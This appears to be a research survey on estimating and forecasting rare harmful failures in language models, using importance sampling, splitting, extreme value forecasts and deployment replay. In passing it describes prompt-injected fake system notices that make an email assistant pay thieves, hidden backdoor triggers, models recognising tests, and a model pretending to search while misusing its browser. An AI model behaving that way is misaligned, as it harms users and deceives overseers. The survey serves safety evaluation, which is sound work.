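Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest application of importance sampling to harmful replies in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, and sampled 10,000 replies to each. Olmo-3-7B gave at least one harmful reply to 17.9% of the requests, and Llama-3.2-1B to 99.5%. When these two models always chose the most likely next token, the shares were 0.3% and 16.6%.

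The researchers steer the model to make harmful replies more common. They record its internal activations on harmful and harmless examples, take the difference between the two averages, and add a multiple of this difference to the activations while the model writes. Stronger steering produces harmful replies more often, but the original model might almost never write those replies. To limit this problem, the researchers either mix the steered model's word choices with the original's or let the original take over after the first few tokens. Once the original takes over, the weight stops changing. A program uses a tenth of the requests to choose the steering strength and the other settings.

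With 1,000 steered samples per request, most estimates were close to those from 10,000 plain samples. Angell and colleagues report that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and that 500 are enough for probabilities around one in 10,000. The claim about 500 samples is less well supported, because at that probability 10,000 plain samples contain one harmful reply on average and none 37% of the time, so the plain estimate is itself very rough. The comparison also leaves out requests for which plain sampling found no harmful replies, which makes the remaining plain estimates about 1.6 times too high on average when the true probability is exactly one in 10,000. Plain sampling is a much better check at one in 1,000, where ten harmful replies give a 95% interval of about 0.05% to 0.18%.

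Their most important finding for red teams is that an estimate for one wording of a request is a poor guide to what happens when users ask for the same thing in their own words. They had another model paraphrase each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, with no attempt to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful reply was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst paraphrase. Plain sampling confirmed that the high-risk paraphrases produce harmful replies quickly. The low estimates are far too low for the team to check (one is $5\times 10^{-12}$), so the exact size of the differences between wordings is uncertain.

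To build the steered model, Angell and colleagues need examples of the failure, but nobody has examples of something that happens once in a billion replies. Yang and colleagues avoid the need for examples by using iterative unalignment, which trains a copy of the model to fail more often. The training signal is a surrogate score, which the program can calculate even for texts in which the failure doesn't occur. For an AI agent that gains elevated permissions and then deletes data, the surrogate might be the probability of issuing a delete command. The training also penalises the copy for departing from the original's word choices. This penalty grows when the weights become too uneven and shrinks when they are stable.

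The tests covered 319 events on GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and on a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion. Most events were the appearance of a particular token somewhere in a text of 10 to 50 tokens. These events are harmless, but estimates of their probability can be checked unusually accurately, because at every position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, including those it doesn't choose. If it gives a certain token a probability of $10^{-10}$ at each of ten positions, the chance that the token appears is about $10^{-9}$, which can be calculated without ever sampling that token. Averaging this calculation over many texts gave reference values with an error of about 1%, even for the rarest events.

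On GPT-2 Small, for events with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-7}$, 128 samples were typically enough to bring 95% of the estimates within a factor of 15 of the true value. This error is large, but still small enough to distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in a billion. On ten-token texts, for events with probabilities between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$, getting 95% of estimates within a factor of ten took about 350 samples for GPT-2 Small and 1,450 for Gemma-2. Plain sampling would have needed around 100 million samples for either model.

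These numbers exclude training, which uses 38,400 texts for each event. With training included, the method still used over 800 times less computation than plain sampling for single-token events with probabilities between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$ on GPT-2 Small. The reduction was much smaller or absent for events that required three tokens in a given order. For the rarest of these, with a probability of about one in 800,000, the method used 35 times less computation than plain sampling. For the most common, with a probability of about one in 400, it used 59 times more.

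The surrogate for a single-token event was also nearly perfect, because it was the average log-probability of the token that defined the event. Nobody has such a good surrogate for a wrong payment. In preliminary experiments by Yang and colleagues, errors grew as the surrogate matched the event less closely.

Dorman and colleagues sample rare texts without training an altered model. Their program cuts a finished text at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and keeps or rejects the result by a rule that favours rare scores. They then combine texts sampled with different strengths of this bias. When Yang and colleagues tested this method on their own events, it worked well for moderately rare ones but found no cases of events with probabilities below about $10^{-5}$, even with 1.38 times the computation of a full run of iterative unalignment. It seems hard to reach a failure that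 looks completely different by making small changes to an existing text.

### How often inputs from a reference distribution cause a failure

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set out the problem for varying inputs and built a benchmark that others still use. The benchmark uses very small models, with one, two or four layers, and eight artificial input distributions, such as random Python tokens or random English words. Each token in an input is independent of the others. The rare event is the model ranking a particular token as the most likely to come next. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on $2^{32}$ inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution, then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. The methods under test could use only $2^{16}$ (65,536) model calls.

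Wu and Hilton tried two versions of importance sampling, both of which use the model's gradients to find inputs that make it more likely to output the chosen token. One changes the probability of each input token separately and did better on the smaller models. The other edits whole inputs step by step, with a procedure adapted from the jailbreak method GCG, and did better on the larger ones. They note that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampler if one can calculate how much more often it produces each input than the reference distribution does.

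Some methods are meant to estimate the probability of failure without finding a single failing input. One records the model's final activations on $n$ inputs and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which gives $n^2$ artificial activations (about 4.3 billion for 65,536 inputs), and counts how many would produce a chosen token. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

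Importance sampling gave the best results, followed by the artificial activations. But Wu and Hilton give an example where searching for inputs doesn't work. If a model computes a secure hash function, which scrambles its input, nobody can find an input that produces a given output, but it is easy to estimate how often that output occurs by treating the outputs as random. A model with a well-hidden trigger might present a similar problem.

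The ranking of the methods partly depends on how one measures error, as Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found on the same benchmark. Wu and Hilton had scored an estimate $\hat p$ of a true probability $p$ by

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1 .$$

An estimate that is ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, compared with 1.4 for one that is ten times too high. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because none of the sampled inputs produced them. Wu and Hilton dealt with this by fitting a correction to the true values, which nobody would have in practice.

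Parulekar and Liu propose a score that stays finite when an estimate is zero and lets the user set how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates. They also test multilevel splitting on the model's activations instead of its inputs. The splitting score is the margin by which the chosen token scores above or below the highest-scoring alternative. When both kinds of error were penalized about equally, splitting did as well as or better than the method with artificial activations. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the method with artificial activations did better, mainly because it tends to overestimate. A company deciding whether to release a model may well prefer an estimate that is too high, but it should know that the method has this bias.

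Splitting on activations avoids estimates of zero, but it can count activations that no text would produce. Its errors also varied considerably from token to token. Even the true values are uncertain at the bottom of the range. An event with a probability of $10^{-9}$ happens only about four times in $2^{32}$ inputs, which gives a relative error of about 48%.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) studies commercial models rather than tiny ones. Its method, RARETRAP, needs only prompts and replies. It defines a reference distribution of prompts by drawing 200 random numbers, converting them into 40 points in the token embedding space of another, smaller model, and taking the token nearest to each point. The resulting prompts are unlikely to read like anything a person would write. RARETRAP then applies splitting in steps of 10%,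 scoring each reply by either its length or its repetitiveness.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the top tenth of the first 1,000 replies had at least 878 tokens. The next two thresholds were 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and 33.5% of the last set reached the target of 20,000. The estimated probability of reaching the target is therefore $0.1^3\times 0.335$, or about one in 3,000, based on 3,700 replies. Plain sampling with 3,700 prompts would have produced about one such reply. For GPT-5.4 at its highest setting, the estimate was 1.3%. Both models generated their replies partly at random, so the estimates include variation in the replies as well as in the prompts. A safety filter blocked 73% of the original prompts for Claude, which makes the two results hard to compare.

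When ten open models were given the same prompts, the estimated share of replies with at least 20,000 tokens ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. The estimates also depended heavily on which model's tokens the prompts were based on. For Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, the estimate was 0.93% with prompts based on Qwen3-0.6B and 54.5% with prompts based on its own tokens. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their results as controlled comparisons, not as estimates of how often users will see these failures.

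### Rare events or realistic ones

| Study | Models | Event | Ground truth | Error | Rarest event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Five open models, including Phi-4 | Harmful reply to a fixed request | 10,000 plain samples per request | Most estimates close to plain sampling | About $10^{-4}$ with a check |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2 | Mostly a chosen token in the text | Token probabilities at every position | 95% of estimates typically within a factor of 15 (GPT-2 Small, 128 samples) | About $10^{-9}$ |
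| Wu and Hilton | Models with 1, 2 or 4 layers | A chosen token comes next | $2^{32}$ plain samples | Better than plain sampling, but many estimates of zero | About $10^{-9}$ |
| Parulekar and Liu | The same | The same | The same | Less bias than the artificial activations, but more variation between tokens | About $10^{-9}$ |
| Eshra and colleagues | Ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Very long or repetitive reply | Plain sampling in four cases | Averages within the 95% interval of plain sampling in all four | About $2\times 10^{-4}$, without a check this deep |

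The studies that estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion cover only harmless events in small models. For harmful replies, or for models that people currently use, the evidence only covers probabilities down to around one in 10,000. This limit is partly unavoidable, because confirming an estimate of $10^{-9}$ by plain sampling takes around $10^{11}$ replies, and only estimates for simple events can be confirmed in a quicker way. A company could use these methods to estimate whether its assistant makes a wrong payment once in a billion emails, but nobody has shown that such an estimate would be right.

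### When judge errors outnumber failures

Most of the results for very low probabilities measure whether a token appears, which a program can check without error. Identifying harmful replies requires a judge, and in plain sampling the judge's false alarms can far outnumber the real failures.

Importance sampling doesn't remove these errors, but it changes how they appear. Suppose the true failure rate is one in a million, the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, and the altered assistant fails half the time but otherwise behaves normally. A real failure then has a weight of $10^{-6}/0.5$, or 0.000002, and an ordinary reply has a weight of about 2, so a single false alarm counts as much as a million real failures. A sample of 1,000 replies includes about 500 ordinary ones, which gives a 39% chance of at least one false alarm and therefore an estimate of at least 0.2%, or 2,000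 times the true rate. If there are no false alarms, the estimate is about right.

People can read the few flagged replies with the largest weights and remove the false alarms. Discarding these replies unread could also remove real failures, because a failure that the altered version produces much less often than the original also has a large weight. A judge that misses half of the real failures does less damage than one that raises false alarms, because it only halves the estimate. But the judge may be unable to detect some failures, and Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harm that evades detection.

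Choosing a better judge is difficult at these rates. By the rule of three, showing that a judge's false-alarm rate is below one in a million would take three million harmless replies with no false alarms. Judge errors also affect splitting if the judge supplies the score, because every round keeps the replies that the judge rates highest, including those it overrates. Trained attackers similarly learned to trigger a moderation model instead of pursuing their assigned goals.

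### Failures that the sampler never reaches

Teams often check an importance sampler by looking at how similar its weights are. This check fails in the example with the two kinds of wrong payment. A typical run contains only miscopied account numbers, which all have the same weight, so the result looks ideal even though half of the failures are missing. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that similar weights don't prove that a sampler has reached every kind of failure.

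A team could build two altered versions from different examples or surrogates and compare their estimates. If the estimates differ by more than chance would explain, at least one version is missing something, but both could be missing the same thing even when the estimates agree. An estimate of zero is especially easy to misread, since it may mean only that the search found no failures.

Access is another limit, because most of these methods need the model's activations, gradients or exact token probabilities. The developer has these, but an outside tester of a commercial model usually doesn't. A tester who can use only prompts and replies has to find a score for how close the model came to failing, which is easy when the failure depends on the length of a reply but much harder when it is a theft.

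None of the five studies estimates failures over a long conversation or a series of actions by an agent. Angell and colleagues show how to extend importance sampling to conversations by multiplying the weights of all the replies, but they leave this to future work. The extension would require a model of how users respond, and multiplying more weights would probably make the combined weight less stable.

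### An attacker doesn't draw from the reference distribution

For accidental failures, the best reference distribution is usually a sample of real use. Angell and colleagues describe using such a sample as a valuable next step, since they chose their own requests to have measurable failure rates. An estimate based on real use becomes outdated when users or their habits change.

A thief chooses emails that work, even if they rarely occur in ordinary mail. A very broad reference distribution could include such emails. Wu and Hilton suggest one wide enough to give some probability to any input a model might receive, in order to detect a model that behaves well only in tests. But suppose a model has 50,000 possible tokens and only one text of 40 tokens triggers the failure. A thief who knows that text uses it every time, but its probability under uniform random choice is about $10^{-188}$, so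 no sampler will find it without some information from the model about where to look.

A fixed-input estimate is more useful for assessing attacks, because it shows what an attacker can achieve by repeating a known input. But an attacker can also look for better wording, and the paraphrase experiment shows how much even an accidental change in wording can matter.

The team can also let an automated attacker write the emails and use its emails as the reference distribution. Importance sampling or splitting can then estimate how often this attacker gets the assistant to pay a stranger, even if it rarely succeeds. The estimate holds only for that attacker, and only until it changes how it writes emails.

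## Forecasting failures at the scale of deployment

Forecasting starts from ordinary tests that may not have produced any failures yet, whereas importance sampling and splitting estimate a small probability by making failures more common. To forecast, a team measures how close the email assistant came to a wrong payment on each of a few thousand emails, looks at how much closer the worst results get as the number of emails grows, and extends that pattern to millions of emails.

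### How the worst case grows

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Engineers use it to estimate, from a few decades of records, how high a river might rise once in a thousand years. Its central result, the Fisher-Tippett-Gnedenko theorem, concerns the maximum of many independent draws. Under fairly general conditions, the rescaled maximum approaches one of only three types of distribution as the number of draws grows. The type depends on the upper tail of the original distribution, where the highest values lie. A tail can end at a fixed limit, thin out roughly exponentially, or thin out so slowly that a few values are far larger than all the others.

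An exponential tail leads to the Gumbel distribution and is the easiest to extrapolate. If one draw in 100 exceeds 5 and one in 1,000 exceeds 7, then one in 10,000 exceeds 9 and one in 100,000 exceeds 11. Each tenfold increase in the number of draws raises the threshold by 2, so 1,000 draws are enough for a forecast about 100,000, provided the tail continues in the same way.

### From near misses to a forecast

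*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) applies this idea to language models. It starts with a query's elicitation probability, the probability $p$ that the query leads to the unwanted behaviour. If one email causes a wrong payment once in 10,000 readings and another once in a billion, a single test of each will almost certainly show no failure, even though the first email is much more likely to cause one.

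Most of these probabilities are tiny and none can exceed 1, so they don't have a convenient tail. Jones and colleagues therefore convert each one to a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p).$$

The score rises with $p$ and has no upper limit. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, one in 10,000 has −2.22, and one half has 0.37.

Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries with a score above $\psi$. If the tail is exponential, the logarithm of this share falls in a straight line:

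$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b .$$

The researchers fit $a$ and $b$ by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, they set $S$ to $1/n$ and solve for the score, which gives

$$Q_\psi(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}.$$

(The paper prints this line with the sign of $b$ reversed.) Undoing the conversion gives the probability:

$$Q_p(n) = e^{-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}} .$$

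Suppose the team tests 1,000 emails. One in 100 has a $p$ of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a $p$ of at least one in 10,000. A line through these two points has $a=-5.68$ and $b=-19.5$. Each tenfold increase in the number of emails then adds 0.41 to the score, which reduces $-\ln p$ by a third:

| Number of emails | Forecast of the highest $p$ |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
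| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

If the assistant read each of the 1,000 test emails once, it would probably make no wrong payments. But the worst of a million emails would cause a wrong payment about once every 15 readings. This forecast is sensitive to the highest scores. If the worst test email had a $p$ of 0.003% instead of 0.01%, this two-point line would give 1.2% for the worst of a million emails instead of 6.5%. Fitting the line to ten points reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

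The same line can also forecast the share of queries for which $p$ exceeds some threshold, and the chance of at least one failure when users send each of $n$ queries once:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

This chance can be high even if no single query is very dangerous, because many small probabilities add up.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 pieces of dangerous chemical or biological information. For each query, they calculated the probability that the target model would reply with one fixed harmful sentence. This calculation takes a single pass through the model and no sampling. They made forecasts using 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared them with the results on 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. For the chance of at least one failure, they reused some queries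 to reach totals of up to 500,000.

For comparison, they also fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which lets the many ordinary queries determine the forecast for the few dangerous ones. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so 1 means a factor of ten:

| Quantity forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest $p$ | 1.7 | 2.4 |
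| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line did better on all three, but its error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of about 50. Its forecasts of the highest $p$ were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of over 2,000 on average. Larger tests improved accuracy, and 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten. Underestimates matter because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The line underestimated the highest $p$ in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the normal distribution.

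A fixed sentence is also only a rough stand-in for harmful help, since a model can word the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies to each query and checked whether a telling keyword appeared anywhere in them. In three-quarters of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest $p$ would exceed 50%.

They also tested 100,000 sets of non-adversarial standing instructions, which gave a model various jobs and personalities and were followed by multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The average forecasting error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the normal distribution. When no instructions in the test had pushed $p$ above 50%, which is when a developer would most need a forecast, the errors were 14 and 18 points.

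Forecasts can also help a red team decide how to spend its budget, which may mean choosing between a cheap model that writes many weak attacks and an expensive one that writes fewer but better ones. Jones and colleagues used a small sample from each model to forecast which would find the more dangerous query for the same money. They chose correctly in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always picking the more common winner. When the true difference was more than a factor of 100, they were right 79% of the time.

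Angell and colleagues made a related forecast using probabilities from importance sampling. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of queries with a probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is $1-F(\tau)^n$. They estimated $F$ from 30% of their 7,725 paraphrased requests and report that the forecast was reliable for the other 70%, the deployment set. This is a fairly easy test, because the deployment set was only about twice as large as the estimation set and nearly every original request must have had paraphrases in both.

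Jones and colleagues' forecasts covered at most three orders of magnitude, because checking longer ones would have taken millions or billions of queries. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries because that is only slightly further on a logarithmic scale. But a short distance on that scale can include many new queries, and some may be unlike any in the test.

### Training a model to fail predictably

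Forecasts can be much less accurate for real prompts. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven open models they tested.

They trace the errors to several causes. Some error is unavoidable because chance determines which queries end up in the test. With ten scores and the usual fitting method, this random variation tends to make forecasts too high even when the tail is perfectly straight, which may explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. A curved tail can make forecasts too high or too low. If the test lacks a rare, dangerous kind of input that occurs in deployment, the forecast will be too low.

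The shape of the tail depends partly on the model, so Schwarzer and Niekum train the model to make the forecast more accurate. At each training step, they split a large set of inputs at random into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They fit the line to the test set and compare it with the highest scores in the simulated deployment. Training reduces

$$\sum_j w_j\left(\hat Q_j - Y_j\right)^2,$$

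where $Y_j$ is the $j$-th highest deployment score, $\hat Q_j$ is its forecast and $w_j$ is a weight.

A model could reduce this error by becoming more dangerous in a predictable way. In one run without a safeguard against this, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore blocks the part of each training signal that would raise the risk of failure on an input, and penalises changes to ordinary behaviour.

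In one experiment, a small language model had to keep a password secret. Only 0.32% of the prompts were especially strong attacks, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none. In another, an agent had to cross a grid without stepping into traps, which appeared in only about 0.15% of layouts. The table shows how many times smaller the squared forecast error became. Calibration means correcting the forecast itself, using its past errors:

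| Method | Password | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration only | Below 6 | 6 |
| Training for lower risk | Below 6 | 15 |
| Training for lower risk, with calibration | Below 6 | 26 |
| Training for predictability | 60 | 14 |
| Training for predictability, with calibration | 75 | 52 |

Training for predictability didn't reduce safety in these experiments. The highest probability of leaking the password fell by about 40 orders of magnitude, both with this training and when Schwarzer and Niekum trained directly for lower risk. In the grid, the agent's average return rose by 27% and its worst result improved. The trained password models answered 14 to 16 of 16 ordinary prompts normally, compared with 15 for the original. In the first runs on the toxic prompts, however, both kinds of training ruined the models' replies, because the penalty for changing ordinary behaviour applied at the wrong point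 in the reply.

The accuracy of a forecast hardly matters once a leak has become 40 orders of magnitude less likely, so a gentler version of the training is more informative. It keeps risks close to their original levels and limits how much the highest scores can bunch together. It reduced the squared forecasting error by a factor of 4.4 for a harder version of the password task and 3.2 for the toxic prompts, which roughly halves the typical error. The models trained this way changed very little and still answered ordinary prompts normally.

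Training against a risk score can also make the score less meaningful. The password score covered only the first word of a reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from a larger model. Before training, 388 contained the password, and after training none did. They only trained models with at most eight billion parameters, and most of their tasks were artificial.

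### Replaying real conversations

A developer with a product already in use can test a new model on what people actually ask. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying information and the model's last reply, and have the new model write that reply. Automated graders count the failures. After the release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the two failure rates.

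OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 releases and tracks 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the use of tools. The simulation's median error was a factor of 1.5. When the rate of disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between releases, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in seven.

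The assumption that rates would not change was harder for the simulation to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's predictions were more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but not on average. It did better when rates changed a lot, and those changes probably matter most to a developer. Its largest error was for a model using its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real product, and estimate that without such differences the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

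Williams and colleagues use realistic prompts but can count only failures that occur, while Jones and colleagues can forecast failures from near misses but used machine-written queries. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At 50 million messages a day, a failure just below that limit would happen about 250 times a day. New kinds of failure are even harder to find, because reviewers first have to notice them. Williams and colleagues assume that a review will detect any new kind that appears at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. Allowing for up to ten new kinds, they can then rule out only those that occur more than about once in 35,000 replies. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

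Jones and colleagues suggest a form of importance sampling for rarer failures. They also recommend building tests from past use, so that a developer could calculate elicitation probabilities for real conversations and extrapolate from them.

### When the tail doesn't continue

All these forecasts depend on future queries resembling the tested ones, and a new attack technique can break this assumption without changing the test results. Suppose one email in 50,000 is a fake system notice, which leads the assistant to pay a stranger 30% of the time. A test of 1,000 emails has a 2% chance of including one. Without one, the test produces the same line as before, and the team forecasts a highest $p$ of 6.5% for a million emails. But a million emails include about 20 fake notices, so the highest $p$ is 30%, and the notices cause about six wrong payments. Once thieves learn that the notices work,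 they will send many more.

A change of users can have a similar effect. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two populations of inputs can be almost identical by standard measures and still have very different worst cases if the deployment is large enough. When they drew test prompts only from the mildest type of attack and deployment prompts from the others, the squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Training for predictability with the same mismatch reduced the error by nearly the same factor as before, but this training requires examples from the new population. Williams and colleagues likewise warn that their results don't show the method can handle a sudden change in a model's abilities, such as access to a new tool.

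A hidden trigger is even harder to forecast. Suppose the assistant behaves perfectly unless an email contains a certain string of characters, in which case it always pays. Emails without the string can have arbitrarily low scores, and their tail can be perfectly straight. Schwarzer and Niekum acknowledge that if scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones, no forecaster who sees only the common ones can predict the rare ones. They propose changing the model, but training can make its response to a trigger more predictable only if the trigger is in the training data. The trigger could even be a sign that the model is being tested. Replaying real conversations helps with this, since GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, about the same as the 5.4% for real ones, while it recognized nearly all conventional tests. But old conversations won't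 contain a trigger that nobody has used yet.

Jones and colleagues say they studied only a change in the number of queries, not in their type. They hope that past queries will be representative for many risks, but acknowledge that attackers adapt and that users find new uses for better models. They also point out that people who search directly for failures can find ones too rare to matter or look in the wrong place.

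The paper's best suggestion is to keep forecasting after release, using the highest elicitation probabilities in live traffic as a warning. If a thief practises on the real email service, his near misses could raise the forecast before he succeeds. There would be no such warning if he prepared the attack on a private copy of a similar model, or if the first use of a hidden trigger caused the damage.

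A team can at least estimate how much traffic its line leaves out by applying the Good-Turing formula to kinds of email instead of kinds of failure. An estimate of 0.6%, as in the earlier example, would mean that about 6,000 in every million emails are of kinds the test didn't include. Any of them could be far more dangerous than the line predicts.

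## Choosing which rare and severe failures to test first

A company can't test every kind of email its assistant might receive, so it has to decide which failures to look for. Random sampling mostly finds frequent failures and can miss rarer ones that do far more damage.

Suppose one email in 100 makes the assistant pay a $1 fee twice (failure A), and one in a million makes it transfer $100,000 to a thief (failure B). A failure's expected harm is its probability multiplied by the damage it does. For A this is one cent per email, and for B it is ten cents. But 1,000 random emails are almost certain to reveal A, while the chance that they reveal B is only

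$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{1000} \approx 0.1\%.$$

If the company repairs every failure it finds, these tests remove on average one cent of expected harm per email through A and a hundredth of a cent through B. A team choosing what to look for should therefore compare failures by

$$p\,h\,d,$$

where $p$ is the probability of the failure, $h$ is the harm and $d$ is the chance that the planned tests will find it. Random testing gives B a tiny $d$, but other kinds of test can raise it a lot.

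The team also rarely knows $p$ for a severe failure. Suppose it considers one in 10,000, one in a million and one in 100 million equally plausible for B. The average is about one in 30,000, which makes the expected harm $3.37 per email instead of ten cents. Almost all of that harm comes from the highest guess, so uncertainty about $p$ can be a reason to test a severe failure earlier. For an attack, $p$ also depends on who attacks and how hard they try, so severity is easier to judge. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) prioritizes chemical, biological and cyber capabilities in its misuse tests because the harm there could be especially large.

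A severe failure also needs a plausible cause to be worth testing first, since anyone can imagine a catastrophe without one. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) argues that red teaming research should prioritize realistic threat models and clear safety specifications for actual products.

### Creating the conditions for a failure

Microsoft's red team starts from a harm and works backwards, and the same approach makes B much easier to find. The thief gets $100,000 only if the account allows transfers of that size and the assistant obeys the thief's email. Suppose one account in 1,000 allows such transfers, and on those accounts one email in 1,000 leads to the theft. Multiplying these gives the original rate of one in a million.

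The company can look up the share of such accounts in its own records, so it only needs to test what happens on them. It sets up test accounts that allow large transfers. Testing 1,000 emails on these accounts has a 63% chance of revealing B, and testing 3,000 has a 95% chance. Reaching 95% on ordinary accounts would take three million emails. The first 1,000 tests remove an average of 6.3 cents of expected harm per email, more than six times the total cost of A.

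Testers can also have more information than a real thief would. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic deliberately gives testers this advantage in its adaptive tests of how well Claude Opus 5.5 resists attacks while it writes code or operates a computer. Damianakis and Psounis warn that the success rates in their own permissive tests neither estimate the risk in real use nor limit what other kinds of attacker could achieve. The company can learn from a successful attack what to repair, but not how soon a thief would have found the weakness. If well-informed testers find nothing, that is better evidence of safety than the same result from poorly informed ones.

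Switching off a safeguard has a similar effect. If a filter blocks 99 of every 100 malicious emails, testers need about 100 times as many attempts to learn how the assistant behind it reacts. With the filter off, they can study the assistant directly and then test the filter separately. Testers can also count near misses. If the assistant prepares the $100,000 transfer and only the confirmation screen stops it, the assistant has failed even though no money has moved. The team should then find out what would lead a user to press "confirm".

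Causing many severe failures on purpose may be dangerous even during a test, which Schwarzer and Niekum give as a reason to prefer forecasts to importance sampling. The email company can use play money, but an agent that attacks computer networks needs a much more secure test environment. In September 2026, AISI used simulations to examine whether GPT-6 Astra carries out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains. Simulations protect outsiders but leave some doubt about whether the model would act the same way in a real network.

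### Learning from the failures of weaker versions

Sometimes the team knows which harm it fears but not which conditions lead to it. Uesato and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, searched for such conditions using weaker versions of the same system. They studied reinforcement learning agents that drove a simulated car or controlled a simulated human-like body. The finished agents rarely failed, so random tests gave little indication of where to look, but less robust versions had failed often. The researchers trained a predictor on those failures to estimate how likely a starting situation was to cause one. They then tested the finished agent on the situations with the highest estimated risk.

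This method needed a median of 198 times fewer test runs than random testing to find a failure in the driving task, and 3,100 times fewer in the humanoid task. The final humanoid agent failed about once in 110,000 runs, so 10,000 random runs would have had a 9% chance of revealing a failure. DeepMind (2019) said the method found failures in minutes that would otherwise have taken days to find or gone unnoticed.

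The predictor can also help estimate the failure rate through importance sampling. Suppose situation $x$ has probability $P(x)$ in ordinary use and causes a failure with probability $f(x)$. If the team tests it with probability $Q(x)$ and uses the usual weights, the variance of a single weighted result is

$$\sum_x \frac{P(x)^2 f(x)}{Q(x)} - \mu^2,$$

where $\mu$ is the true failure rate. This is smallest when $Q(x)$ is proportional to $P(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$. For two equally common situations with failure probabilities of one in 100 and one in 10,000, the best ratio of tests is therefore 10 to 1, although the first is 100 times as dangerous. Since the team has only the predictor's guess at $f$, it also needs some tests of situations that the predictor considers safe.

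A simpler method is to replay the exact situations in which earlier versions failed. This takes very few runs, but it can miss every remaining failure, because training may have fixed those cases. The predictor can also flag similar situations that no version has met, but it still depends on weak and strong versions failing in related ways. Suppose early versions of the email assistant fell for letters posing as a bank, and later training made the assistant obey anything that looks like a system notice. A predictor trained on the early failures would direct testers to the bank letters instead of the fake system notices.

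Later methods for language models use related ideas. Angell and colleagues steer a model towards harmful replies, and Yang and colleagues train a copy of it to fail more often, so both create a weaker version of a model that has already been trained. Climbing the Hill, the attacker trained on increasingly robust targets, shows how well experience with other models can transfer. On AgentDojo, Damianakis and Psounis found that its first attempt broke 42.6% of scenarios for Qwen3.6-35B, compared with 10.4% for the benchmark's own template. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, however, it broke only five of 97 scenarios in up to 100 attempts, one more than the template alone. The training transferred well to a moderately robust model but barely helped against a much stronger one, where a developer would need it most.

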